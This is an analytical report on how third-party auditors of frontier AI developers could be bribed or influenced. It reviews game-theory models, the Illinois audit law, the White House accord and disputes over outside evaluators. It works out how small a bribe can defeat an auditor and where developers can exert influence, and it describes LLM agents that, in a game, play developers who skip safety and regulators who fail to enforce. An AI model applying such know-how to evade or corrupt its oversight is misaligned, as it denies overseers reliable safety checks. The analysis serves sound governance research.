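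Other models of reputation run into the same problem. In Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, players help only those with a good reputation, and keeping track of reputations costs $k$ per player. Players who use the records without paying are always $k$ ahead, so eventually nobody pays and the records disappear. The proposed remedy resembles the fund that fines non-funders. Players pay in advance, and those who don't are refused help, whatever else they have done. If people who mean to help fail to do so with probability $e$, a population of payers is stable when

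$$\frac{1-e}{1+e}(b-c) > k.$$

With $b = 1.5$, $c = 1$ and a 1% error rate, the left side is 0.49, which exceeds the paper's cost of 0.3. The remedy has a familiar weakness, because players who pay but still help non-payers can spread by drift.

In *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity*, Nakamura and Dieckmann (2016) instead let specialised monitors collect the information and sell it to players. A monitor can save money by inventing records, but two competing monitors can still become reliable if their clients switch to the better one quickly, before changing their own behaviour. Monitoring could also be publicly funded. *Institutions of public judgment established* (2024) analyses how often a tax-funded institution would need auditing to prevent bribery.

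A field experiment in Indonesia suggests that people do leave checking to others. Olken (2005), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Engineers later dug samples from the roads to estimate their actual cost, which Olken compared with the reported spending. In some villages, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40%. Less money for wages went missing, but the invitations had no effect on how much went missing from spending on materials, which made up about three-quarters of the total.

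Villagers seem to have known less about the missing wages than about the missing materials, so better information doesn't explain the difference. But workers stood to recover stolen wages for themselves, while the benefit of stopping theft of materials was spread across the village. By contrast, telling villages that a government audit was certain, rather than 4% likely, reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, and the villagers didn't have to organise or fund those audits. The experiment concerned officials who stole, not umpires who took bribes, so it supports the argument about free-riding more than the cycle.

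### What the model leaves out

Lee and colleagues list several things they left out:

- games with more than two players, and players who know something about each other
- information about umpires that is incomplete, wrong or manipulated
- players who differ in how readily they defect, and umpires who differ in how readily they take bribes
- umpires who take a bribe and punish anyway
- the risk of offering a bribe to someone who may be honest
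- higher-level umpires who can punish lower ones, and a government that loses revenue and votes when corruption reduces investment

They expect penalties from a higher level to work much like the loss of clients, but they didn't model this. The comparison holds only if that higher level is honest and has a reason to keep checking.

The model also assumes that people behave differently once they know an umpire is corrupt. In one of five experiments in *Corrupt third parties undermine trust and prosocial behaviour between people* (Spadaro, Molho and colleagues, 2022), 503 people each saw someone report die rolls for money, and the reported rolls were either suspiciously lucky or not. That person could then punish players in a prisoner's dilemma. Participants trusted their partner, a stranger, slightly less when the punisher seemed dishonest (about a quarter of a standard deviation), and lower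 trust was associated with less cooperation. Participants learned about the punisher for free, so the experiment doesn't show that people would pay to find out.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that documented cases of regular corruption cycles are hard to find. They suggest that frequent random switching, chance, delays and layers of government may hide the cycles. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because it would fit both cycles and constant corruption.

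They are more confident about the remedy, and call transparency the main tool against corruption. In their model, it works because cooperators who know an umpire is corrupt can leave. Without that option, it can fail. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran bribery games between AI agents who couldn't leave, and found that disclosing bribes and fines reduced group earnings when one member always free-rode and offered the leader a small bribe.

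## How AI auditors are chosen, paid and checked in 2026

In the umpire models, all the players pay the umpire, and each can walk away from a corrupt one. Often only the company being inspected pays an AI auditor, and the people a false report would endanger have no part in hiring it. In the United States, the rules for choosing, paying and checking these auditors come from one state law, a few bills and a voluntary accord.

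### The Illinois law

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to make frontier AI developers hire independent auditors. California and New York already had laws on safety disclosures and incident reports, but neither requires an audit.

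The audit rule covers "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than \$500 million in revenue the year before. Each must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which deals with catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The section requires large developers to publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries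 of the risks from models they use internally, and make no materially false statements about any of this.

The audit doesn't have to establish that a model is safe. Developers write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so an honest auditor could give a clean report to a company with lax thresholds. The audit also needn't directly cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section of the Act. The framework does have to describe how the company responds to incidents.

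The Act has two main rules on independence. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. In the earlier notation, the second rule sets $F_1$ equal to $F_0$, so the fee itself adds nothing to the bribe $T$.

Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can impose security rules, such as a ban on copying documents or taking notes, or a requirement to read everything on its premises. These rules guard against leaks that could expose trade secrets or help an attacker, but they could also leave a later inspector with few records for checking the auditor's work.

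The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The report also lists the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods, and the lead auditor signs it. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, but within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer makes the redactions but must describe and justify them. The Act also provides for a redacted version when the attorney general asks to see the report.

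A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes false statements about its compliance can be fined up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, \$1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is also roughly the starting price that Brundage and colleagues gave for an audit in which the auditor gathers most of the evidence directly. The first fine alone would therefore give a developer little financial reason to buy a thorough audit, although bad publicity and the larger fines for repeat violations might.

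These penalties all apply to developers. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that knowingly signs a false report, creates no auditor's licence that the state could revoke, and requires no back-checks (second, independent inspections of a sample of audits).

The Act does create something like the punishment funds in the models. Large developers share the state's costs of administering the law, and from 2027 none of them may operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying the fee. If a company doesn't pay, the state can charge it an amount equal to what it owes. In the models, a fund lasts only if the expected fine on non-funders is larger than the fee. A company charged by Illinois would pay twice the fee if the charge comes on top of what it owes, but would lose little by waiting for the state to act if the charge only recovers the unpaid fee. Either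 way, a company would find it hard to hide, because the state will publish a list of those that have filed.

That money goes to a state agency that the developers didn't choose. Auditors, by contrast, get their fees from the developers that hired them.

### Bills that would go further, or wider

The three state laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement rules apart from the Illinois audit, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed this shared framework as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

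Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. AB 1405 would require them to enrol in a new state register and give the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. State approval could keep out obviously unfit certifiers, but if developers can choose among the approved ones, lenient certifiers may still attract more business than strict ones.

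In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported parts of the bill in September 2026, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer that expects to pay for audits anyway can have a selfish reason to support such a law, because its rivals would have to pay too and could no longer gain an advantage by leaving the cost to others.

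The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a separate discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. Complying with a federal law could eventually satisfy the Illinois law, but only if the federal rules include independent audits that are about as strict as Illinois's or stricter.

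### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire auditors sooner than any of these laws would make them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

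1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and attempts by models to break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

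The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US will stay with self-regulation. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

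The signatories attached dates to the accord in early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. (Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, but the December list names SpaceX.)

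Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will presumably check. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the board committee may meet before any audit is complete, and a company could keep all five dated promises before its auditor had finished any work.

The accord also leaves its most important terms undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't settle who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules favouring accredited assessors, but the gaps are real. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs. An evaluator might try to get dangerous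 answers out of a model without looking at how the company decides whether to release it.

### Who the auditors are

Neither the Illinois Act nor the accord creates a register of qualified auditors, so there is no official count of them. The organisations that could do some of the work have different sources of funding.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, relies on donations. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. The UK's AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the government. Firms such as Schellman sell assessments to the companies they assess, an arrangement known as "auditee pays".

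Public or charitable funding stops developers from influencing auditors through fees, but auditors still need developers to give them access. The Illinois Act gives the hired auditor, but not other outside testers, a right to the necessary materials. Under the accord, access depends on what each company puts in its contract.

Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system, so a developer that wants a complete audit may have to hire a team with both. An auditor with only one kind of expertise may depend on the developer to explain the rest.

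### Where influence can enter

A developer can reward a favourable report without handing over cash. The table lists the main things it can offer or withhold, and any rule the Illinois Act has on each.

| Point of influence | What the developer can offer or withhold | Illinois rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Next year's contract | Developer chooses; no limit on how long it keeps the same auditor |
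| Scope | Easier questions | Audit must cover the section on catastrophic risk, including the developer's own framework |
| Fees | A bonus for a clean report, or other paid work | No pay that depends on the result; no explicit rule on other work |
| Access | Documents, staff and models | All "reasonably necessary" materials, under the developer's security rules |
| Later jobs | Employment for the auditor's staff | None |
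| Equity | Shares in the developer | No financial interest between the two organisations; report must disclose staff conflicts |

*Selection* matters every year because the developer decides whether to renew the auditor's contract. It may also matter before the first official audit. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, which is sensible for a company that wants to find its problems early. But a trial also shows the developer how strict an auditor is, so it could try two firms in private and hire the more lenient one for the audit whose results it has to publish. The Act doesn't require it to disclose the other firm's findings.

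An audit with a narrow scope can produce a misleading report even if every sentence in it is true. In Desai's example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, tests what the contract covers and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the major risks fall outside that scope. Illinois limits this problem by setting a minimum scope. Under the accord, an audit covers only whether a company's controls are working, and the company decides what those controls are.

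The ban on result-dependent fees doesn't clearly cover payment for other work. An auditor that hopes to sell the developer consulting services has a reason to please it, even if the audit fee is flat. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so a consulting contract may or may not count as one. Desai adds that a firm may end up assessing controls it helped to design. Reporting a flaw in them would then mean criticising its own work as well as its client's.

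Access can come with conditions on what the tester may publish. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report, which it said wasn't true of its other published reports. OpenAI had a legitimate reason for the review, since it had shared sensitive information, but readers can't tell what the report would have contained without it. The Illinois Act doesn't let developers approve the auditor's conclusions, though they do redact the public copy.

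The Illinois General Assembly set no rule on whether auditors' employees can later work for the developers they inspect. An employee can inspect a developer in March and go to work there in April, without the cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

The Act is stricter about share ownership by auditing firms than by their employees. A firm can't own part of the developer it audits. If one of its employees owns shares, the report has to disclose the conflict, but the Act doesn't plainly bar that person from working on the audit. An employee with \$200,000 in shares would lose \$20,000 if a damaging report cut the share price by 10%. The shares therefore give the employee the same incentive to avoid such a report as a \$20,000 bribe would.

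### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on what the developer's employees are willing to tell it. This can be contentious, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, they also said they feared the company's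 communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record doesn't show who is right. A company has to be able to protect confidential information, and an employee who has good reasons for talking to an evaluator might still break a reasonable rule. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may become more cautious. If they no longer know what they may tell an outside evaluator, they will probably tell it less, and the evaluator can't include what they withhold in its reports.

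The Illinois Act wouldn't fully solve this problem. Once it takes effect in 2027, it will protect employees who work on serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or specified people inside the company, but not if they report them only to the outside auditor. Another law might protect an employee who tells the auditor that the company has withheld a document, but this section of the Act doesn't. The auditor has a right to see the document, but can use that right only if it knows the document exists.

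### Are there standards for these audits?

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objects that there are no recognised standards for auditing frontier AI and no certified auditors. If so, a law that requires audits makes companies pay for audits that nobody knows how to do properly.

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the standards usually called that were written by accountants for audits of financial statements. They can help an auditor decide how much evidence to collect or how to record a conflict of interest, but they contain no method for deciding whether a developer has properly tested, for example, a model's ability to assist in a cyberattack.

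Supporters of audits reply that the Act requires demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an auditor doesn't need a certificate that doesn't yet exist. They also point out that the first audits are more than a year away, which leaves some time to write standards. Desai adds that the assurance profession has spent decades developing rules on competence, independence and quality in finance, cybersecurity and privacy that AI auditors could adapt. One new service, from the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC, combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. That is a useful start, but testing an AI agent for business customers is a much narrower task than auditing how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risks.

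These replies are good reasons to start audits before the standards are complete, but they do less to address the risk of bribery. Without an agreed method, an auditor who wants to please a client can choose a lenient one and defend it as professional judgement. A later inspector might disagree with the result but would struggle to show that it was dishonest. Vague standards therefore lower the exposure probability $q$, the chance that someone discovers a false favourable finding and holds it against the auditor.

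It also matters who writes the standards. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. They know more about frontier models than almost anyone else, so leaving them out would be a mistake. But if they alone decide what counts as a good control, they can make a favourable audit easier to get without influencing any auditor.

### Has anyone bribed an AI auditor?

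As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a bribe to an auditor of a frontier AI developer. Neither side in the dispute at OpenAI claims that METR received a payment or favour in return for a finding.

This is only weak evidence that such auditors are hard to bribe. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, and the six signatories still have until the end of the month to hire their auditors, so there have been few opportunities for this kind of bribe. Bribes would also be hard to detect, because nobody routinely repeats an auditor's work to check for them, and there is no payment to trace when an auditor is influenced by the hope of future work.

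## Models of AI auditors, and what a bribe does to them

Nobody can yet observe how AI auditors behave when honesty costs them money, so researchers have used evolutionary game theory to predict it. They have mostly studied whether an auditor would pay for a thorough inspection, and less often whether it would accept a bribe for a favorable result.

### A race between developers

In Bova's model, pairs of AI companies race to bring a new capability to market, and the government requires them to use an auditor. A company can develop safely, at a cost of 1, or skip the safety work. Skipping it makes the company faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize.

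The auditor moves first. A good auditor invests in tools and skilled staff and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor auditor saves the money and catches none. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one, so the unsafe company has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival.

In the main example, the prize is worth 100 per unit of time, unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast, and an unsafe winner has a 60% chance of disaster. The table shows what a company earns, apart from a constant that Bova leaves out.

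| Auditor | Company | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| Poor | Unsafe | 40 | 30 |
| Good | Safe | 49 | 39 |
| Good | Unsafe | 36 | 25 |

(One of the printed formulas seems to omit the speed advantage. Including it raises the 40 to 60 and the 36 to 44, but doesn't change the outcome.)

Under a poor auditor, a company that can't predict its rival's choice gets an average payoff of 24 by being safe and 35 by being unsafe. Imitation leads companies to skip safety, and each ends up with 30 when it could have had 49. Under a good auditor, being safe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does.

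Bova calls the conditions in which companies choose to be unsafe, although they would jointly do better by being safe, the "dilemma zone". Let $p$ be the chance that an unsafe company avoids disaster and $s$ its speed advantage. With a large prize and no effective auditor, the zone is

$$\frac{1}{3s} < p < \frac{1}{s}.$$

For $s = 1.5$, this means a chance of disaster between 33% and 78%. (The paper prints its two inequalities the wrong way round, but its description and its example fit this range.)

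Companies can see how much the auditor has invested before they decide whether to be safe. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only when they face a good auditor. Which way of paying auditors works depends on this last group.

### Why paying for violations fails

Without government help, a good auditor earns 1 less than a poor one. The government wants to make up the difference, but it can't tell the two apart. If it pays both the same amount, being a poor auditor remains more profitable.

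An obvious solution is to pay $g$ for each violation caught, since only good auditors catch any. Bova called this a "bounty" in a preprint and an "adversarial incentive" in the published paper. The alternative is a "vigilant incentive", which pays every auditor $g$ but takes it back from any who miss a violation. The table shows what auditors earn under each scheme when $g$ is 1.2.

| Companies are | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
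|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, poor auditors earn more than good ones in every row. A bounty above about 1.67 would make good auditors better off while all companies are unsafe, but it wouldn't help for long. Once companies learn to comply in front of good auditors, those auditors find no violations and earn nothing to cover their investment. They stop investing, and the companies go back to skipping safety. The bounty doesn't reward auditors for deterring violations, which is the most valuable work a good auditor does.

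Bova adds that auditors paid per violation have a reason to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when companies are behaving well. A rating system that gave auditors credit mainly for exposing companies could have the same effects as a bounty.

### Paying auditors unless they miss something

With the vigilant incentive, the bottom row of the table reverses. A good auditor deters the conditional companies and keeps its payment, while a poor auditor lets them get away with a violation and loses it. If poor auditors catch violations with probability $p_l$, and the cost gap between good and poor auditors is $k$, then investing pays when

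$$g > \frac{k}{1 - p_l^2}.$$

The square appears because an auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both unsafe companies in the race. In the main example $k$ is 1 and $p_l$ is 0, so any payment above 1 is enough. If poor auditors caught half of all violations, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because those auditors would lose it less often.

The other rows show why some auditors still don't invest. When companies are always safe, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so auditors become complacent and unsafe companies can return. When companies are always unsafe, even a good auditor usually misses at least one of the two companies and loses its payment. Recovery then relies on drift, because conditional companies behave exactly like always-unsafe ones under poor auditors and so can become common by chance. Once they are common, good auditors do better.

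### What the result depends on

Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to ten made no difference. Reducing the number of companies from 50 to ten made their behaviour more random, and auditors then invested less often in the dilemma zone and more often where the risk was low. Bova concludes that auditing might no longer be enough to protect society from the systems of large companies.

The result for ten auditors is less reassuring than it looks, because auditors in the model don't compete for business. Their number therefore affects only how they learn from one another. Bova expects that if they did compete, fewer auditors would mean fewer good ones.

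The vigilant incentive also fails if the government mixes in too much of the bounty. A mixture with 10% bounty still worked, but auditing collapsed at 20%, because the vigilant part of the payoff has to stay above 1 to cover the cost gap. With a total of 1.2 to spend, the bounty can't take more than a sixth of the budget.

As expected, a larger cost gap made the same payment less effective, and a heavy penalty for auditors who failed to prevent a disaster eliminated poor auditing except where the risk was very low. Bova warns that if good auditors also risked this penalty, perhaps nobody would want to be an auditor.

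More auditing can make outcomes worse in this model, because auditors can slow companies down even when the risk is too low to justify it. A detection rate of about 60% worked best. A government regulator that always inspected thoroughly stopped all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but caused much larger losses outside it.

These warnings about overregulation depend heavily on who a disaster harms. In the basic model, a disaster harms only the company that caused it, and social welfare is the sum of company payoffs. In Bova's illustration for large language models, with a disaster risk of around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage, this model treats most auditing as excessive. Few people outside the company would accept that trade. When Bova added harm to outsiders worth 20% of the technology's benefits, auditing looked much better, and with large enough outside harms, overregulation stopped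 being an important concern.

### Adding a bribe

Bova acknowledges that companies may reward auditors for approving their systems, and that these rewards could be larger than anything the government offers, but the model does not include them. The following extension, which is not in the paper, adds a bribe $T$ to the vigilant incentive.

An auditor that invests and reports honestly receives $g$, pays the extra cost $k$, and ends with $g - k$. Suppose that another auditor invests nothing and sells a clean report. It receives the bribe, and it also keeps the government's payment unless someone discovers the violation, which happens with probability $q$. On average it ends with $T + (1-q)g$. Honest auditing therefore pays better only if

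$$qg > k + T.$$

Bova's calculations assume that the government always finds out about a missed violation, so $q$ is 1. With $k = 1$ and $g = 1.2$, a bribe above 0.2 is then enough to stop an auditor from investing.

An auditor that has already invested is harder to bribe, because it can't recover that money by hiding a violation. It compares $g$ for reporting the violation with $T + (1-q)g$ for hiding it, so the bribe $T$ has to exceed $qg$, or 1.2 in this example. A developer that plans to break the rules can therefore save money by approaching the auditor before it has hired the people who would find the violation.

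The next table shows how large the government's payment must be before auditors will invest and stay honest.

| Bribe | Always discovered | Discovered half the time | Discovered one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 60 |

The first row shows that discovery matters even if nobody offers a bribe. With a payment of 1.2, auditors invest only if the government discovers more than 83% of missed violations. That condition is hard to meet, since the government hires auditors partly because it can't find violations itself.

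Bova's advice on how much to pay auditors also conflicts with making them resistant to bribes. To avoid overregulation, Bova suggests keeping $g$ only a little above the cost gap. But the difference between $g$ and the cost gap is exactly the largest bribe that an auditor can resist before it invests, even if discovery is certain, so keeping $g$ this low lets a small bribe succeed.

A bounty makes it more expensive to bribe an auditor that has found a violation, because an auditor that hides one gives up the whole bounty, whether or not anyone would have found out. If half of missed violations come to light, then under the vigilant incentive a bribe of just over 0.6 is enough to silence such an auditor, but a bounty of the same size raises the price to 1.2. However, the bounty gives auditors little reason to look for violations.

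The model doesn't show whether a developer could afford these bribes, because it doesn't measure the payoffs of auditors and developers on a common scale. Auditors compare their earnings only with those of other auditors, and developers only with those of other developers. If every auditor payoff were a thousand times larger, and auditors responded to differences in payoff a thousand times less strongly, the model would behave exactly as before. A developer racing for a prize of 100 therefore might not find a bribe of 0.2 easy to pay.

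Suppose a thorough audit costs \$500,000 more than a basic one, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimates. The government's payment in Bova's example would then be \$600,000. If a thorough audit were certain to discover non-compliance, a bribe of just over \$100,000 would stop the auditor from investing in one, and a bribe of just over \$600,000 would silence an auditor that had already invested. For a developer with \$500 million in annual revenue, the smaller bribe is less than two hours' revenue. The hope of a follow-up contract, worth \$400,000 in the earlier example, would also be enough to stop the auditor from investing.

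Neither the Illinois Act nor the White House accord offers auditors a payment that they would lose if they missed a violation, so $g$ is zero in the formula. Something else has to keep auditors honest, such as professional pride, legal liability or the fear of losing future business.

### Users who care whether regulators do their job

The money at risk can come from outside the government. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators, which may be private audit firms. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to make it safe, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules. Regulators receive funding when users adopt the system.

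In the basic version, regulators get that funding whether or not they enforce anything. Enforcement only adds to their costs, so they never gain by it. Harsher penalties for developers don't help, because regulators still have no incentive to impose them.

Alalawi and colleagues first tried rewarding regulators for catching violators, much like Bova's bounty. If $x$ is the share of users who adopt, $y$ the share of developers who comply, $c_R$ the cost of enforcement and $R$ the reward minus the cost of punishing, a regulator gains from enforcing only if

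$$x(1-y)R > c_R.$$

The left side is zero when every developer complies. In one example $R$ is 1.5, $c_R$ is 0.5 and everyone adopts, so regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers comply only while more than a third of regulators enforce. This can produce an endless cycle in which regulators relax enforcement once developers comply, and developers then stop complying.

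The second remedy worked better. If users can see a regulator's reputation and refuse to adopt AI when it is bad, a regulator that stops enforcing loses its funding. With funding of 4 and full compliance, a regulator that enforces gains 3.5 if enforcement costs 0.5, but loses 1 if it costs 5. This conditional trust therefore led to safe development when regulation was cheap and failed when it was expensive. The umpire model is similar, in that umpires stay honest because dishonest ones lose clients.

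The same bribe calculation applies here, although Alalawi and colleagues don't make it. If users discover a corrupt regulator with probability $q$, the regulator earns more by staying honest when $q$ times the funding exceeds $c_R + T$. With funding of 4, a cost of 0.5 and certain discovery, it earns more by refusing any bribe below 3.5. If users find out only a quarter of the time, that limit falls to 0.5. Discerning users can therefore deter corruption as well as a vigilant government, but only if they detect it as reliably.

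### Language models in the same game

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the roles in this game to AI agents. In each run, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large (both from 2024) played the user, the developer and the regulator. The agents received the payoffs, couldn't communicate, and played either one round or ten.

The two models often behaved differently. In single rounds, letting users condition their trust on the regulator's reputation made GPT-4o's agents more trusting and more compliant, even when regulation was expensive. With Mistral Large, it led users to refuse to adopt, developers to make unsafe systems and regulators not to enforce, even when regulation was cheap. Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o became less cooperative, while Mistral Large's agents did so at first but then recovered.

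Buscemi and colleagues also gave the agents personalities, such as a strict regulator or a cautious user. In most of these runs, users didn't adopt and developers didn't comply. Overall, the agents were more pessimistic than the mathematical model predicted.

If switching language models can reverse the effect of conditional trust, the experiment is weak evidence about what human regulators would do. It is more relevant to organisations that plan to let AI agents make such decisions, but they would have to test the models they use.

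### Who discovers a false report

Everything so far depends on someone discovering missed violations and corrupt regulators. Journalists could do this, since developers don't hire them, but investigating costs them money too.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators who advise users about either developers or regulators. When the commentators always report accurately on developers, users follow their advice, developers make safe products to win customers, and formal regulation becomes unnecessary. When they report on regulators instead, users can tell which regulators are doing their job, and good regulation survives unless it costs too much.

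Balabanova and colleagues then let commentators decide whether to investigate. One that doesn't investigate saves the cost $c_I$ but gives wrong advice with probability $p_w$. Wrong advice costs it the reputational benefit $b_I$ that it would have earned by being right, and a further loss of $c_w$. If a share $y$ of users follows the advice, investigating pays when

$$y\,p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I.$$

Suppose uninvestigated advice is wrong half the time, and the reputational stakes $b_I$ and $c_w$ are both 1. An investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile if more than half of users are listening. If it costs 5, $b_I + c_w$ must exceed 10 even when everyone listens. When commentators had little reputation to gain or lose, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

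*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI development without a regulator. Users can adopt every AI system, adopt none, follow free but worthless advice, or pay for a source that is usually right. In this model, journalism can keep developers working safely if it is accurate enough and neither the journalism nor the safety work costs too much.

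The paid source also tends to lose its customers, because users save money by adopting products without checking when nearly all of them are safe. In one example, the source is right 90% of the time and costs 0.05, a safe product is worth 0.4 to a user, and an unsafe one causes a loss of 0.8. Paying for the source is better than adopting everything only when more than about 12% of products are unsafe. Users therefore stop paying once developers comply. Unsafe products then return, and users start paying again.

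The cycle can also fail to start. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million combinations of starting strategies, and 38.6% ended with developers making only unsafe products and users adopting none. In simulations with random switching, populations could escape that outcome. Even so, journalists would be most useful for exposing bribed auditors when few people suspected bribery.

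### Trust as checking less often

Users can also do some of the checking themselves. *Trust as Monitoring* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking a partner less often, and studies users who deal with the same developer for many rounds.

In the main example, a trusting user checks every round until the developer has behaved safely three times in a row, and then checks a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, the user makes an average of 4.75 checks instead of ten. If a check reveals an unsafe system, the user goes back to checking every round.

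The population can settle into three stable outcomes: developers are unsafe and nobody adopts, developers are unsafe and everyone adopts, or developers are safe and everyone adopts. The last is stable only if the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the extra cost of making it safe. Trusting users don't change which outcomes are stable, but they can make the safe outcome easier to reach when the cost of checking is low.

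A penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5 fall well short of that condition, but low-cost checks could still keep development safe. When each check cost 0.5, safe and unsafe development alternated, and at a cost of 1 safe development collapsed. Bashir and colleagues repeated the test with players who learned from their own experience instead of copying others. Cooperation then survived higher checking costs, but it still disappeared when a check cost 2.

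The model has no regulator who could take a bribe, so the penalty always follows when a user adopts an unsafe system. Bribery would weaken the penalty. With a penalty of 1 and a safety cost of 0.5, safe development would no longer be stable if cheap bribes excused more than half of violations. Users would then need to keep checking, which they hoped to avoid by relying on a regulator.

### Models that come close to bribery

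A search in December 2026 found no published model of AI auditing that clearly includes a developer bribing its auditor. Bova names Lee and colleagues' umpire model as a possible starting point for such a model.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether a company has removed people's data from a trained AI system, as privacy rules can require. The company weighs the performance it would lose by removing the data against the risk of a fine and a forced correction. Its payoff has no term for bribing the auditor.

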